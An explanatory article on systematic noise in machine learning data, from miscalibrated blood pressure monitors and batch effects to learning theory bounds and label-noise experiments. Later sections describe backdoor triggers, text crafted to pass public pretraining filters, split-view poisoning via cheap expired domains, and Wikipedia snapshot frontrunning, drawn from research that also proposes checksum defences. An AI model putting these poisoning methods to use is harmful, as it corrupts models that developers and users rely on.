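# Systematic noise in machine learning datasets: tampered sources, mixed populations and their effect on models

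## What makes noise in a training set systematic?

Systematic noise is error in a dataset that shares a direction or pattern instead of scattering around the truth. It matters in machine learning because a machine learning system gets its behaviour from data rather than from hand-written rules. To build a spam filter, for example, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a mathematical function until the function's outputs fit many example messages. The fitted function is the model, and the examples are its training set.

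A training set can be pictured as a table. In *Data Quality and Inference Errors*, a textbook chapter on errors in large datasets, Biemer treats the rows as records, one for each person or thing, and the columns as features, the properties measured or noted. In supervised learning, another column holds the label, the answer that the model should learn to give. A hospital's table might have a row for each patient, with age, weight and blood pressure as features and whether the patient later had a stroke as the label. A source is whoever supplied the rows, such as a website, a paid annotator, a hospital or a laboratory. Large training sets usually merge many sources, and according to Biemer, much of the merged data is "found" data, which somebody produced for another purpose.

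### Two clinics and one faulty machine

Suppose two clinics each send 5,000 blood pressure readings to a training set, and both clinics' machines are imprecise but right on average. Each reading is too high or too low by some amount, and the error on one reading doesn't help predict the error on the next. Errors like these, which are independent from record to record and have no common direction, are random noise.

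In a second version, the first clinic's machine is perfect and the second clinic's machine always reads 5 millimetres of mercury (mm Hg) too high. No single reading looks odd, because a patient at 121 appears as 126 and both are ordinary values. But all 5,000 of the second clinic's readings are now too high, which raises the average of the whole set by 2.5 mm Hg, and anyone who compares the clinics will find a false difference between their patients.

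Biemer writes the distinction as y = μ + b + e, where y is the recorded value, μ is the true value, b is an error shared by every record from one source, and e is an error specific to one record. The faulty machine has a b of 5, and Biemer's own example, a badly calibrated speed sensor on a highway, has a b of −4 miles per hour. If b is zero at every source, only random noise remains. If b varies from source to source with variance σ², the errors on any two records from the same source have a covariance of σ², so they tend to err in the same direction. Whether an error counts as systematic therefore depends partly on how the records are grouped. Across a thousand clinics, each with its own b, the values of b would scatter much as random errors do, but within any one clinic b would still shift every reading by the same amount.

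Real blood pressure monitors show both kinds of error. Warneke, Lebelt and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and device objectivity in oscillatory blood pressure measurement*, used two certified monitors on the same 65 healthy adults over four visits. Successive readings from the same monitor on a rested person differed by 3 to 5 mm Hg on average, some up and some down. The gap between the monitors was larger, with resting systolic pressure (the higher number in a reading) averaging about 112 on one and about 123 on the other. The study compared the monitors only with each other, so it shows a systematic difference but not which monitor was wrong.

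Leung, Hiremath and colleagues (2024) explain in *Implications of Inaccurate Blood Pressure Measurement on Hypertension Prevalence* that the international standard for blood pressure monitors sets separate limits on average error and scatter. The average difference from a reference instrument must stay below 5 mm Hg, and the standard deviation of the differences must stay below 8. To see what a constant error of 5 would do, they added 5 to the readings in a national Canadian health survey. Nearly 1.3 million people, 5% of the adults the survey represents, moved from normal to hypertensive. Because the diagnosis comes from the reading, an error in a feature became an error in a label. Subtracting 5 moved only about 25,000 people the other way, largely because the survey counted anyone on blood pressure drugs as hypertensive regardless of their reading.

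Systematic noise can push some values up and others down. *Beyond the Evidence of the New Hypertension Guidelines* (2005), a review of measurement practice, cites a British study that found doctors' readings were biased towards the nearest 10 mm Hg. Such rounding raises some values and lowers others, so the average may barely change. With a diagnostic threshold of 140, however, a true 137 becomes 140 and counts as hypertensive, while no value of 140 or more rounds to below 140, so the only labels that change are those that become hypertensive.

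### Accident, carelessness and sabotage

None of these errors requires intent to harm, and some are accidents. *A Survey on Blood Pressure Measurement Technologies* (2024) reports that sensors age, collect airborne dirt and drift away from their settings even in a machine that nobody uses. Failing to recalibrate them is careless. *Beyond the Evidence of the New Hypertension Guidelines* describes a check of 1,462 devices in English general practices, in which 9.2% were wrong by more than 5 mm Hg and only one practice in 54 had an arrangement for maintenance and calibration.

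The remaining cause of systematic noise is sabotage. Tampered data are records that someone deliberately altered or planted, and poisoning is tampering with training data to change what a model learns. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a vocabulary for such attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines data poisoning as an attack in which the attacker controls part of the training data. The attacker may want the model to fail in general, or only on a few chosen cases.

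A backdoor is a subtler result of poisoning. The model learns a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. In an image, the trigger might be a small white square. In the clinic data, an attacker could plant records of very sick patients, all with a pulse of exactly 77 and the label "healthy". A model trained on these records might judge every other patient correctly but still label a patient "healthy" whenever someone enters their pulse as 77. To exploit the backdoor, the attacker has to influence the model's later inputs as well as its training data.

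Different causes can produce the same kind of error, and an algorithm receives the erroneous data without the cause. Wrong labels can come from an annotator who misread the instructions or from label flipping, NIST's term for an attack that changes only the labels. Wrong features can come from a fault like the one in the clinic machine, or from a column that does not contain what its heading says. Biemer imagines a table of Twitter posts with a column that is meant to mark any of seven words for cannabis but marks only two of them. Every estimate of cannabis use based on that column could be too low.

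Planted records are rows that do not belong in the table. Biemer mentions searches and posts by automated programs, some malicious and some merely gathering information or publicity. Duplicates have a similar effect without fake content, since a person who posts a hundred times takes up a hundred rows.

Every value in a dataset that mixes populations may be accurate. If the second clinic serves a retirement town, its patients really do have higher blood pressure, and its readings mislead only a model meant to describe the general public. This is why it is useful to define corrupted data relative to a model, as records that do not follow the distribution the model is meant to learn, whatever the cause. A similar problem in genetics is population structure, the differences in how often genetic variants occur in groups with different ancestry. Even if the laboratory reads every variant correctly,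 a dataset that mixes the groups can suggest false conclusions.

### Two models of corruption

Statisticians must specify how bad the data may be before they can prove anything about learning from it. They usually do this with the contamination fraction, ε, which is the share of the training set that is corrupted. Two models differ in the kinds of corruption they allow within that share.

The older one comes from the statistician Peter Huber, who proposed it in 1964. The learner receives records from the mixture

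(1 − ε)P + εQ,

where P is the distribution that the model should learn and Q is any other distribution. Each record comes from P with probability 1 − ε and from Q with probability ε, and nothing on the record shows which. If the clinic with the faulty machine had supplied only 1,000 of the 10,000 readings, and if its patients resembled the others, ε would be 0.1 and Q would be P moved up by 5. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, point out two restrictions on Huber's imagined opponent. It chooses Q without looking at the good records, and it can add bad records but cannot take good ones away.

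Their survey mainly uses a stronger model that lifts both restrictions. First, n records come from the true distribution. An adversary then inspects all of them and replaces up to εn with arbitrary records before the learner receives the data. With 10,000 readings and an ε of 0.01, the adversary may replace up to 100. It could pick the 100 highest readings, which belong to the patients in most danger, and substitute unremarkable values. The learner's table would then lack the most severe cases and contain no values that look unusual. Huber's model does not allow this, because its adversary cannot choose which good records disappear.

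Diakonikolas and Kane require ε to be below one half, and the original example, with 5,000 readings from each clinic, suggests why. When the two machines disagree by 5 and each supplies half the data, it is impossible to tell from the readings alone whether one reads high or the other reads low. Below one half, a majority of the data is still reliable, and a robust estimator uses that majority to keep its error bounded when a limited share of the data is arbitrary. The median of a single column is robust because an extreme value affects it no more than any other value on the same side of the middle, whereas a single extreme value can shift the mean by any amount.

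The "adversary" in such definitions is a mathematical convenience that represents the worst that could happen to a fraction ε of the records. It need not correspond to any person. A procedure that withstands every possible replacement of 1% of the data also withstands a broken machine that spoiled 1% of it, however the machine broke.

### Biology and security in one theory

That reasoning explains why researchers so often treat laboratory errors and deliberate attacks together. Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues (2019) give two motivations for *Sever*, their method for removing outliers during training. One is biological data such as gene expression measurements, where mislabelling and measurement errors create systematic outliers that take painstaking manual work to remove. The other is poisoning, for instance through a fake user account. In both settings, they write, the outliers are "not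 'random' but are instead highly correlated", perhaps with a complex internal structure that is hard to model. They therefore adopt the strong adversary and do not try to describe the errors in advance. Their theorems cover that adversary in full, but their experiments only added bad records, which is closer to Huber's model.

*Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2019) considers the same cases in terms of who supplies the data. Its reasons to distrust a source include differences in devices or processing methods between genetics laboratories, incompetent or malicious crowd workers, and adversaries who modify data.

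Vassilev and colleagues draw the boundary more narrowly, leaving failures that don't involve an attacker out of their vocabulary. This makes sense in a guide to attacks, because an attacker, unlike a worn sensor, adapts to a defence. A more serious difficulty for the common theory is that both models of corruption assume that most records are clean, which can be false in biology.

Batch effects can make noise in a training set systematic. Biologists often process samples in batches, on different days or in different laboratories. Hornung, Boulesteix and Causeur (2016), in *Combining location-and-scale batch effect adjustment with data cleaning by latent factor adjustment*, define batch effects as systematic differences between batches that do not come from the biological signal of interest. Every sample belongs to a batch, so the error can affect every sample slightly. *Propensity scores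 as a novel method to guide sample allocation* (2023) cites an examination of nine large public datasets that found batch effects in all of them. In the worst case, 99.5% of the features were correlated with a technical variable, such as processing date. That figure counts features rather than samples, and the correlations may be weak, but it does not suggest that the errors were confined to a few samples.

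Batch effects do the most damage through confounding, in which a third factor linked to two others creates a false association between them. Suppose the clinic whose blood pressure machine reads too high also treats most of the region's diabetics. The merged data will then show a link between diabetes and high blood pressure that is partly due to the machine, and a model will learn it. Confounding can also hide a real association, if the machine that reads too high is in the clinic whose patients have lower blood pressure.

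For errors of this kind, it helps to model sources instead of single records. Konstantinov and Lampert give each source its own distribution, which may be near the target or far from it, and set no limit on how many sources can be bad. But they need a reference dataset, a small set of records that the learner has reason to trust. The learner compares each source with this dataset to decide how much weight to give it.

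Often, though, nobody has recorded which batch or population each row came from, so an analyst has to look for the groups in the data, commonly with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction in which the records differ most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they differ most after that, and so on. A table with thousands of columns can then be plotted on two or three axes, and if the rows form clusters, something large separates them. *svaseq* (Leek, 2014) uses such components to estimate batch effects in sequencing data, but first isolates the part of the data that only the artefacts affect. This precaution is necessary because PCA ranks directions by how much the data vary along them, whatever the cause, so the first axis may reflect a difference between machines, a difference in ancestry or the disease under study.

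## Why does more data cancel random noise but not systematic noise?

Suppose an analyst averages n readings of a quantity whose true mean is 0. The readings scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and a fault changes 2% of them by 5 units. The analyst can't tell which readings are faulty, so the average includes them all.

If the fault is as likely to subtract 5 as to add it, the errors are random. They raise the variance of a reading by 0.02 × 5² = 0.5, from 1 to 1.5. Averaging n independent readings divides the variance by n, so the typical error of the average is √(1.5/n), or about 1.22/√n. This is 0.12 for 100 readings and 0.0012 for a million. The analyst can make up for the fault by collecting 50% more readings.

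If the fault always adds 5, the average rises by 0.02 × 5 = 0.1, regardless of the number of readings.

| Number of readings | Typical error, random sign | Typical error, always +5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0012 | 0.10 |

With 100 readings, the constant shift and the random scatter cause similar amounts of error in the average. Beyond about 150 readings the shift causes more, and at a million the scatter has almost no effect. The analyst would then report an average of 0.1 with a margin of error of about 0.002. That range excludes the true value, so the extra data would have made a wrong answer look more certain.

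Replacing the mean with the median, which is robust, reduces the shift to about 0.026. But this shift doesn't shrink as n grows either, and such small shifts can add up in a table with many columns.

Adding data from more sources helps reduce systematic noise. Averaging more records from one clinic shrinks only the e in Biemer's equation and leaves b, the clinic's own error, unchanged. If K clinics contribute equally and their values of b are independent, with a mean of zero and a variance of σ², the average of those values has a variance of σ²/K. For blood pressure machines with a σ of 5 mm Hg, the average over two clinics is typically off by 3.5 mm Hg and the average over 100 clinics by 0.5, however many patients each clinic measures. Adding clinics doesn't reduce the error in this way if they all bought the same faulty machine, because their errors are then not independent.

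### Wrong labels at random

Similar arithmetic applies to the labels used to train a classifier, a model that assigns each record to a category. Its error is the share of records it gets wrong. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, give the example of a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers by searching travellers. Sometimes the official misses a smuggler's contraband, or detains an innocent traveller because someone else has hidden contraband in the luggage. They assume that each label is wrong with probability η, independently of the traveller and of every other label, and that η is below one half, since at exactly one half the labels would be random and contain no information.

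A classifier with a true error of d can disagree with a noisy label in two ways. Either the classifier is wrong and the label right, which has probability d(1 − η), or the classifier is right and the label wrong, which has probability (1 − d)η. The measured error is the sum of the two:

η + (1 − 2η)d.

Because 1 − 2η is positive, a classifier with a lower true error also has a lower expected measured error. With an η of 0.3, true errors of 5% and 10% become expected measured errors of 32% and 34%. Both figures are far too high, but the better classifier still has the lower one. The learner can therefore choose the classifier that disagrees with the fewest labels, as Angluin and Laird propose, without knowing which labels are wrong.

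Random noise shrinks the gap between the two classifiers from 5 percentage points to 2, and the number of records needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size. An analyst who scores both classifiers on the same records therefore needs roughly 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many records as without the noise. This factor is 6.25 when η is 0.3, as it is here, 100 when η is 0.45, and 2,500 when η is 0.49.

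Angluin and Laird turned this reasoning into a guarantee for a learner that chooses among N candidate rules. Any rule with a true error above ε has a measured error that exceeds the correct rule's by at least s = ε(1 − 2η) on average. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent outcomes is likely to stray from its expected value. It shows that (2/s²) ln(2N/δ) examples are enough to find a rule with an error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million candidate rules, an ε of 0.05 and a δ of 0.01, this gives about 15,000 examples when η is 0 and about 96,000 when it is 0.3. If the labels are known to be perfect, about 370 examples are enough, because the learner can reject a rule the first time an example contradicts it. With noisy labels, this method would soon reject the correct rule too.

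The guarantee covers how much data is needed, but not how long the computation takes. Angluin and Laird also showed that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is intractable in general, but they gave a fast method for one important class of logical formulas.

### One source with every label wrong

Two training sets might each have 6% of their labels wrong. In one, the errors are random. In the other, they all come from a single clinic that supplies 6% of the records and mislabels every one, perhaps because it uses 0 for "sick" and 1 for "healthy" when everyone else does the reverse. The clinic's records are also recognisable, for instance because it measures weight in pounds.

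The correct rule has a measured error of 6% in both sets, whether the errors are random or all come from one clinic. Suppose a rival rule gives the opposite answer for that clinic and the correct answer for every other. If the errors are random, the rival's measured error is 0.06 + 0.88 × 0.06, or about 11.3%, which is higher than the correct rule's. If the errors all come from the one clinic, the rival's measured error is zero. Training favours rules with low measured error, so in this case it favours the wrong rule, and more records from the same mix of clinics make that rule's advantage clearer.

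This depends on the clinic's records being recognisable. If they look the same as the other records, a model cannot treat them differently. Then 6% of the labels are wrong for every combination of features, and the effect on the classifier is much the same as flipping 6% of labels at random.

*Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) states the requirement formally. Let ρ₊(x) and ρ₋(x) be the chances that a record with features x has the wrong label when its true label is positive and when it is negative. The paper assumes that ρ₊(x) + ρ₋(x) is below 1 for every x, so that labels are informative about each kind of record, not just accurate on average. The sum is 2 for the bad clinic's records but averages only 0.12 over the whole training set, so a check of the overall error rate would miss the problem.

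### The limit for malicious noise

In 1985, Leslie Valiant, whose 1984 definition of learning Angluin and Laird used, proposed a model of how much corruption a learner can withstand if someone chooses it to do the most harm. With probability β, an adversary who knows the correct rule and the state of the learning algorithm chooses an entire record, features as well as label. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) calls such models adversarial and calls Angluin and Laird's benign, because benign noise affects all examples in the same way.

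Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that no learner can guarantee an error below ε once β reaches ε/(1 + ε). For a target error of 10%, the limit on β is 9.1%, and for a target of 1% it is just under 1%. Neither more examples nor more computing power raises this limit. The result holds for any set of candidate rules in which at least two partly overlap.

The proof constructs a dataset that supports two rules equally well. In a simplified version, suppose that a tenth of a hospital's honest records describe patients on a certain drug, and that only two rules are possible. One rule correctly classes these patients as high-risk, the other classes them as low-risk, and the two agree about everyone else. Of 1,100 records, 1,000 are honest, and 100 of those describe patients on the drug with the correct label. The adversary supplies the remaining 100 records,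 all of them patients on the drug with the label "low-risk". Among patients on the drug, the learner now has 100 records supporting each rule.

If the truth had been low-risk, an adversary could have produced an identical table by planting 100 high-risk records. The learner can only guess, and a wrong guess misclassifies a tenth of the honest patients. A thousand times as much data would still leave a tie, with 100,000 records on each side. In general, the tie occurs when the adversary's share of the data, β, equals the share made up of honest disputed records, (1 − β)ε, which gives β = ε/(1 + ε). An adversary with a larger share can produce the same tie by supplying honest records some of the time.

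Learning is possible when the malicious share β is below the limit, but the number of examples needed rises steeply as β approaches it. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, when β is Δ below the limit, a learner needs at least on the order of ε/Δ² examples, plus a term that depends on how flexible the set of rules is. Halving Δ quadruples the ε/Δ² term.

*Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* describes an algorithm that tolerates malicious noise slightly above the ε/(1 + ε) limit by producing a rule that makes some of its predictions at random. The hospital example suggests why this works. A rule that tosses a coin for each patient on the drug gets half of them wrong on average, so its error is 5%, while a rule that gets them all wrong has an error of 10%.

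The adversary puts all of its wrong labels on the one group where they can be as numerous as the correct ones. The same number of wrong labels spread over all patients would do little. A laboratory that mislabels only the patients on one drug could produce the same tie by accident. Given enough data, random flips at a rate of 30% are easier to overcome than either of these concentrated errors.

Even random label flips can be hard to overcome if the learner is given examples of only one class. Kearns and Li showed that a learner given only positive examples and an upper bound on the noise rate faces the same limit of ε/(1 + ε) under random label noise. Without negative examples, it has no evidence that a record which sometimes appears among the positives is mislabeled.

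### Label noise in neural networks

These theorems apply to learners that can search through all the candidate rules. A neural network consists of layers of adjustable numbers, and training changes these numbers in small steps, each of which reduces the error on a batch of examples. This process is not guaranteed to find the best available rule, so experiments are needed to determine whether random errors cancel in a neural network.

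In an early test, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017, *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*) kept a fixed number of correctly labelled images and added images with random labels. With 100 random labels for every correct one, a network still recognised 91% of the handwritten digits in MNIST. About 11 of every 101 labels were correct, compared with 10.1 if all had been random. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a network reached 85% accuracy with ten random labels for every correct one.

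Their explanation is that each example pushes the network's weights in some direction. Within a batch, the pushes from random labels roughly cancel because they point in different directions, while those from correct labels add up. Larger batches did make the networks more robust, and when the researchers simulated an infinitely large batch, adding noise no longer reduced accuracy. With ordinary batches, noisier data required more correct labels, as in Angluin and Laird's theory. To reach 90% on MNIST, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for every correct one, and 10,000 when there were fifty.

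Rolnick and colleagues also tested errors with a pattern. They used 20 noisy labels for every correct one on MNIST and gave each digit a preferred wrong label, which they made more common until it matched the correct one. The pattern alone did little harm. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the wrong label was nearly as common as the correct one, which is also the condition that causes harm in Kearns and Li's proof. But the noise depended only on the digit, not on the particular image, and the study deliberately left out adversarial noise.

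*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives a theoretical version of the result for uniform noise. With K classes and enough data, some kinds of network approach the best possible classifier as long as the share of wrong labels is below (K − 1)/K, the point at which the correct label stops being the most common one. This limit is one half for two classes, as in Angluin and Laird's model, and 90% for ten.

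More recent experiments let the noise depend on the image, which is closer to how people make mistakes, since unclear images are easier to mislabel. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, used PathMNIST, a collection of about 107,000 images of colorectal tissue in nine classes. For uniform noise, they chose wrong labels at random. For input-dependent noise, they first trained a network on correctly labelled images, then drew each wrong label according to how likely the network rated each alternative. They trained an ordinary network three times on each version of the data and recorded its accuracy after its best pass through the training set and over the last five passes.

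| Wrong labels | Uniform noise, best epoch | Uniform noise, last epochs | Input-dependent noise, best epoch | Input-dependent noise, last epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.4% | 84.0% | 93.3% | 86.0% |
| 50% | 93.8% | 52.3% | 76.6% | 56.5% |
| 90% | 13.4% | 10.2% | 20.8% | 15.1% |

At a noise rate of 20%, the noise pattern made almost no difference, but at 50%, input-dependent noise lowered accuracy at the best epoch by 17 percentage points more than uniform noise did. When uniform noise affects 50% of labels, the wrong labels split among eight classes, so each gets about 6% and the correct label remains far more common. Under input-dependent noise, most of the wrong labels for an image may go to one plausible alternative. The noise rate also varied from image to image, and where it exceeded 50%, that alternative could become more common than the correct label. At 90%, even uniform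 noise exceeds the limit Priebe and colleagues identified, 89% for nine classes, so the collapse in accuracy there is expected.

Errors that depend on the input are also harder to remove by majority vote. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) repeated each noise process ten times and counted how often each record received a wrong label. Uniform noise spread errors evenly over the records in a class, while input-dependent noise repeatedly mislabeled the same records. Taking the majority of ten labels per record will remove most random errors but will often keep the input-dependent ones.

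*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) compares two kinds of input-dependent label noise on CIFAR-10 at similar rates. In an existing benchmark, imperfect classifiers labelled clear images and got 47.8% of the labels wrong. The researchers made their own benchmark by damaging the images, having four models label the damaged versions, and giving each original image one of the models' labels. This produced 47.3% wrong labels when they reduced the contrast and 49.2% when they added pixel noise.

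The damage caused many different objects to be given the same wrong label. Pixel noise raised the share of images labelled "frog" by 22 percentage points, and only 24% of the images with that label showed frogs. In the existing benchmark, the largest increase for any class was 8 points, for "truck". Ordinary training did only slightly worse on the new benchmarks, reaching 59.1% and 60.6%, compared with 63.3% on the existing one. Co-Teaching, a method designed for noisy labels, fell from 65.8% to 42.8% and 44.9%. It trains two networks, and each selects the easiest examples to fit for the other to train on. This assumes that wrong labels are hard to fit. When many wrong labels follow one pattern, they become easy to fit, so the method can keep them and discard correct ones.

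At noise rates of about 10% and 20%, the two kinds of noise gave similar results. Co-Teaching also works on some input-dependent noise. In the PathMNIST experiment at 50% noise, Ma and colleagues found that it raised the best accuracy from 76.6% to 91.9%. Its success depends on where the errors fall, which is hard to know in advance.

Studies of other tasks mostly show the same pattern. *Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training of deep learning-based echocardiography* (2026) tested networks that outline parts of the heart in ultrasound images. The researchers made some of the training outlines incomplete, distorted their boundaries or merged neighbouring regions. A standard network still performed fairly well when the affected regions varied at random from image to image, but systematic errors degraded its outlines more. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard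 and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) tested a model on problems with long strings of digits. The model tolerated random replacement of up to 80% of the labels in its final round of training, but did worse when trained on data it had generated itself than on randomly corrupted data of similar accuracy. Its own mistakes had a bias that further training reinforced.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found the opposite in models trained to predict graded human ratings, such as how much better one answer is than another. A systematic shift in the training ratings barely affected performance on clean validation data, while random errors steadily reduced it. According to the paper, random errors destroy the order of the ratings, whereas a shift only miscalibrates them. Similarly, if a clinic's blood pressure monitor reads 5 mm Hg too high for everyone, the patients stay in the right order,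 so the error doesn't harm a model that only has to rank them. Systematic noise matters when it changes something the model's task depends on.

### Random errors that do lasting harm

Random noise can also mislead a model. In the PathMNIST experiment with 50% uniform noise, accuracy fell from 93.8% at the best epoch to 52.3% by the end of training, as the network learned the errors one by one even though they had no pattern. *LoD* (2025), a paper on detecting unfamiliar data, describes this as a general tendency of networks to fit the correctly labelled examples first and then begin to memorise the rest, whatever their architecture or training procedure.

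Angluin and Laird's guarantee doesn't exclude this, because the number of examples it requires grows with the logarithm of N, the number of candidate rules. A network large enough to reproduce any labelling of n records can represent at least 2ⁿ rules. The logarithm of N is then at least 0.69n, and the formula always requires more than the n records that exist.

Stopping training early avoids much of the damage. Ma and colleagues held back some records from training as a validation set, with labels just as noisy as the training labels, and stopped when accuracy on that set peaked. Under 50% uniform noise, this gave an accuracy of 93.0%, almost as good as the best epoch. According to the label-flip formula, random flips lower the measured accuracy of every version of the network, but the best version still scores highest, so noisy validation labels can be good enough for choosing when to stop.

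A falling error on the training set does not show that a network is learning the right pattern, because the network can also lower that error by memorising randomly assigned labels. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 4,916 correctly labelled photographs and 1,228 with labels assigned at random. The training loss, which measures how badly a network fits its training labels, kept falling. Memorisation becomes less of a problem as the data grow relative to the model, and the theorem of Priebe and colleagues covers even some networks with more adjustable numbers than examples.

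Random noise in the inputs can do damage that no number of extra records will repair. Suppose that the risk of stroke rises in a straight line with true blood pressure, x, but that the training set contains x + u, where u is random measurement error. A regression, which fits a straight line to the data, then finds a slope equal to the true slope multiplied by

var(x) / (var(x) + var(u)).

The number of patients doesn't appear in this fraction. The line is too flat because the highest readings come disproportionately from people whose measurement error happened to be positive. Their true pressure is lower than the reading, so they have fewer strokes than people whose pressure is really that high. The reverse happens among the lowest readings. Random error in the outcome doesn't flatten the line, since it is unrelated to the reading and averages out. Angluin and Laird considered only label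 errors for a related reason. Noise that alters the examples themselves also changes the distribution from which the learner receives them.

The international standard for blood pressure monitors allows their errors to have a standard deviation of up to 8 mm Hg. If patients' true pressures have a standard deviation of 15 mm Hg, errors from a monitor at that limit shrink the estimated slope to 225/(225 + 64), or 0.78, of its true value. Studies of a thousand and a million patients would both underestimate the effect of blood pressure by 22%, though the larger study would have a narrower margin of error.

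The flattened line is still the right one for predicting strokes from equally noisy readings. But it understates the effect of true blood pressure, and it would be wrong for readings from a more precise monitor. If errors are independent, averaging four readings per patient would cut the noise variance from 64 to 16 and the underestimate from 22% to about 7%. Measuring four times as many patients once each would leave the underestimate at 22%.

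## How can outsiders tamper with data collected from the web?

The adversary in Kearns and Li's proof can put any record into the training set, but an outsider on the web can only publish material that other people may or may not collect and keep. The amount of corrupted data that reaches a model therefore depends on how much outsiders publish and how much of it gets through the collection process.

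### From web page to training set

Language models, the models behind chatbots, learn mostly from web pages. Programs called crawlers save copies of these pages, and many developers start from the copies in Common Crawl, a public archive. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in one openly published training set, Dolma 3, and all of the documents in two others, DCLM and FineWeb.

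The crawler's operator chooses which sites to visit and when. A site's owner can use a robots.txt file to ask crawlers to stay away, or can limit how many pages one visitor may fetch. An outsider can influence what the crawler collects by publishing a website or by adding to a page that accepts comments or edits.

A saved web page is code that mixes the main text with menus, scripts and advertising. The developer chooses an extraction program, which keeps the main text and discards most of the rest. Anything an outsider adds to the page survives extraction only if the program treats it as main text.

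The developer also controls the filters that come next. In the Dolma 3 process, simple rules remove pages that come from blocklisted addresses, are too short or too long, or contain too many symbols or too much repetition. A language filter keeps pages that contain at least two very common English words and that a small classifier rates as more than 65% likely to be in English. A quality filter uses another classifier to score the text and removes pages that fall below a threshold for their topic. Deduplication removes repeated documents, so someone who publishes the same page a thousand times may add only one record.

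An outsider can influence the filtering only through the text itself. Because Dolma 3's filters are public, anyone can test in advance whether a text would pass. The filters are meant to catch poor writing rather than false claims. Graf and colleagues had a language model write a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia, and the comment passed every filter.

### Links whose contents change

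Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, because storing the images would be expensive and distributing them could breach copyright or privacy. Anyone training on such a dataset has to download each image from the site that hosts it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, pointed out that the image at an address can change after the maintainer has added the address to the list. They call the resulting attack split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and later users see different content.

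Their study focused on expired domain names. When an owner stops paying for a domain name, anyone else can take it over and put new images at the old addresses. In 2022, the researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets. Expired domains hosted 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million, and 6.48% of those in PubFig, a set of celebrity faces from 2010. Using prices from July 2023, they estimated that controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images, would cost less than $60 a year.

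New datasets can also link to expired domains, which outsiders can buy and use to serve different images. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and some domains expired in that time. On the day of its release, someone could have bought the domains that hosted 0.1% of its images for $1,000.

The new owner of a domain controls the images but not the captions, which are in the published list. Changing the images is still enough to concentrate errors on one target. In a test on their own computers, Carlini and colleagues took 1,000 LAION-400M images whose captions contained a word such as "apple" and replaced them with copies of a single unrelated picture. They did this for ten words, using a different picture for each, then trained a model on the result. The model gave the picture the chosen wrong label in 60% of cases, although the copies of each picture made up only 0.00025% of the dataset.

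This kind of attack affects only people who download the dataset after the images change. To find out whether people were still downloading the datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains from each one, returned an error message to every request for an image, and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

Researchers who checked two image datasets collected from the web found no sign of malicious tampering. For CC3M, a set of 3.3 million images, they had the original files for comparison. Only one of the larger domains had both changed owners and begun to serve different images, which were advertisements from a domain-name speculator. They also checked several thousand domains in LAION-400M and found nothing malicious.

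### Edits timed to a snapshot

Wikipedia forbids crawlers from copying its live site and instead publishes regular snapshots of all its articles. Anyone can edit most articles, and volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes. But a snapshot preserves whatever is on a page when the copying program reaches it, even if a volunteer corrects the page soon afterwards. An attacker can exploit this by making an edit just before the page is copied, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning.

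The copying program worked through the English articles in a fixed order and at a steady speed, so the researchers could usually predict when it would reach a given article to within about half an hour. They used 18 months of editing history to estimate how long malicious edits last. From the two results, they calculated that an attacker could get altered versions of 6.5% of English articles into a snapshot. The figure was higher for 22 of the 35 other languages they examined, and reached 25.3% for one.

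These are predictions based on past edits, because the researchers considered it unethical to vandalise Wikipedia as a test. They made cautious assumptions about timing and allowed only one attempt per article, but they acknowledge that Wikipedia would probably block anyone who tried to alter so many articles.

The damage would also depend on how much of a training set comes from Wikipedia. Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model, but Graf and colleagues put its share of Dolma 3 at 0.067% of documents. Altering 6.5% of Wikipedia's articles would affect about 0.004% of Dolma 3's documents. Wikipedia often makes up a larger share of training sets in other languages.

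### Checksums and delays

Carlini and colleagues propose cryptographic checksums to deal with links whose content changes. A checksum, or hash, is a short code computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the code, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same code. The maintainer records the hash of each image when collecting the image, and the program that later downloads it discards any file whose hash does not match.

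The maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M and CC3M, added hashes of the images after the researchers contacted them. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged. Three datasets published after the paper first appeared still had no hashes. Two older face datasets had them, but almost none of the available download scripts checked them.

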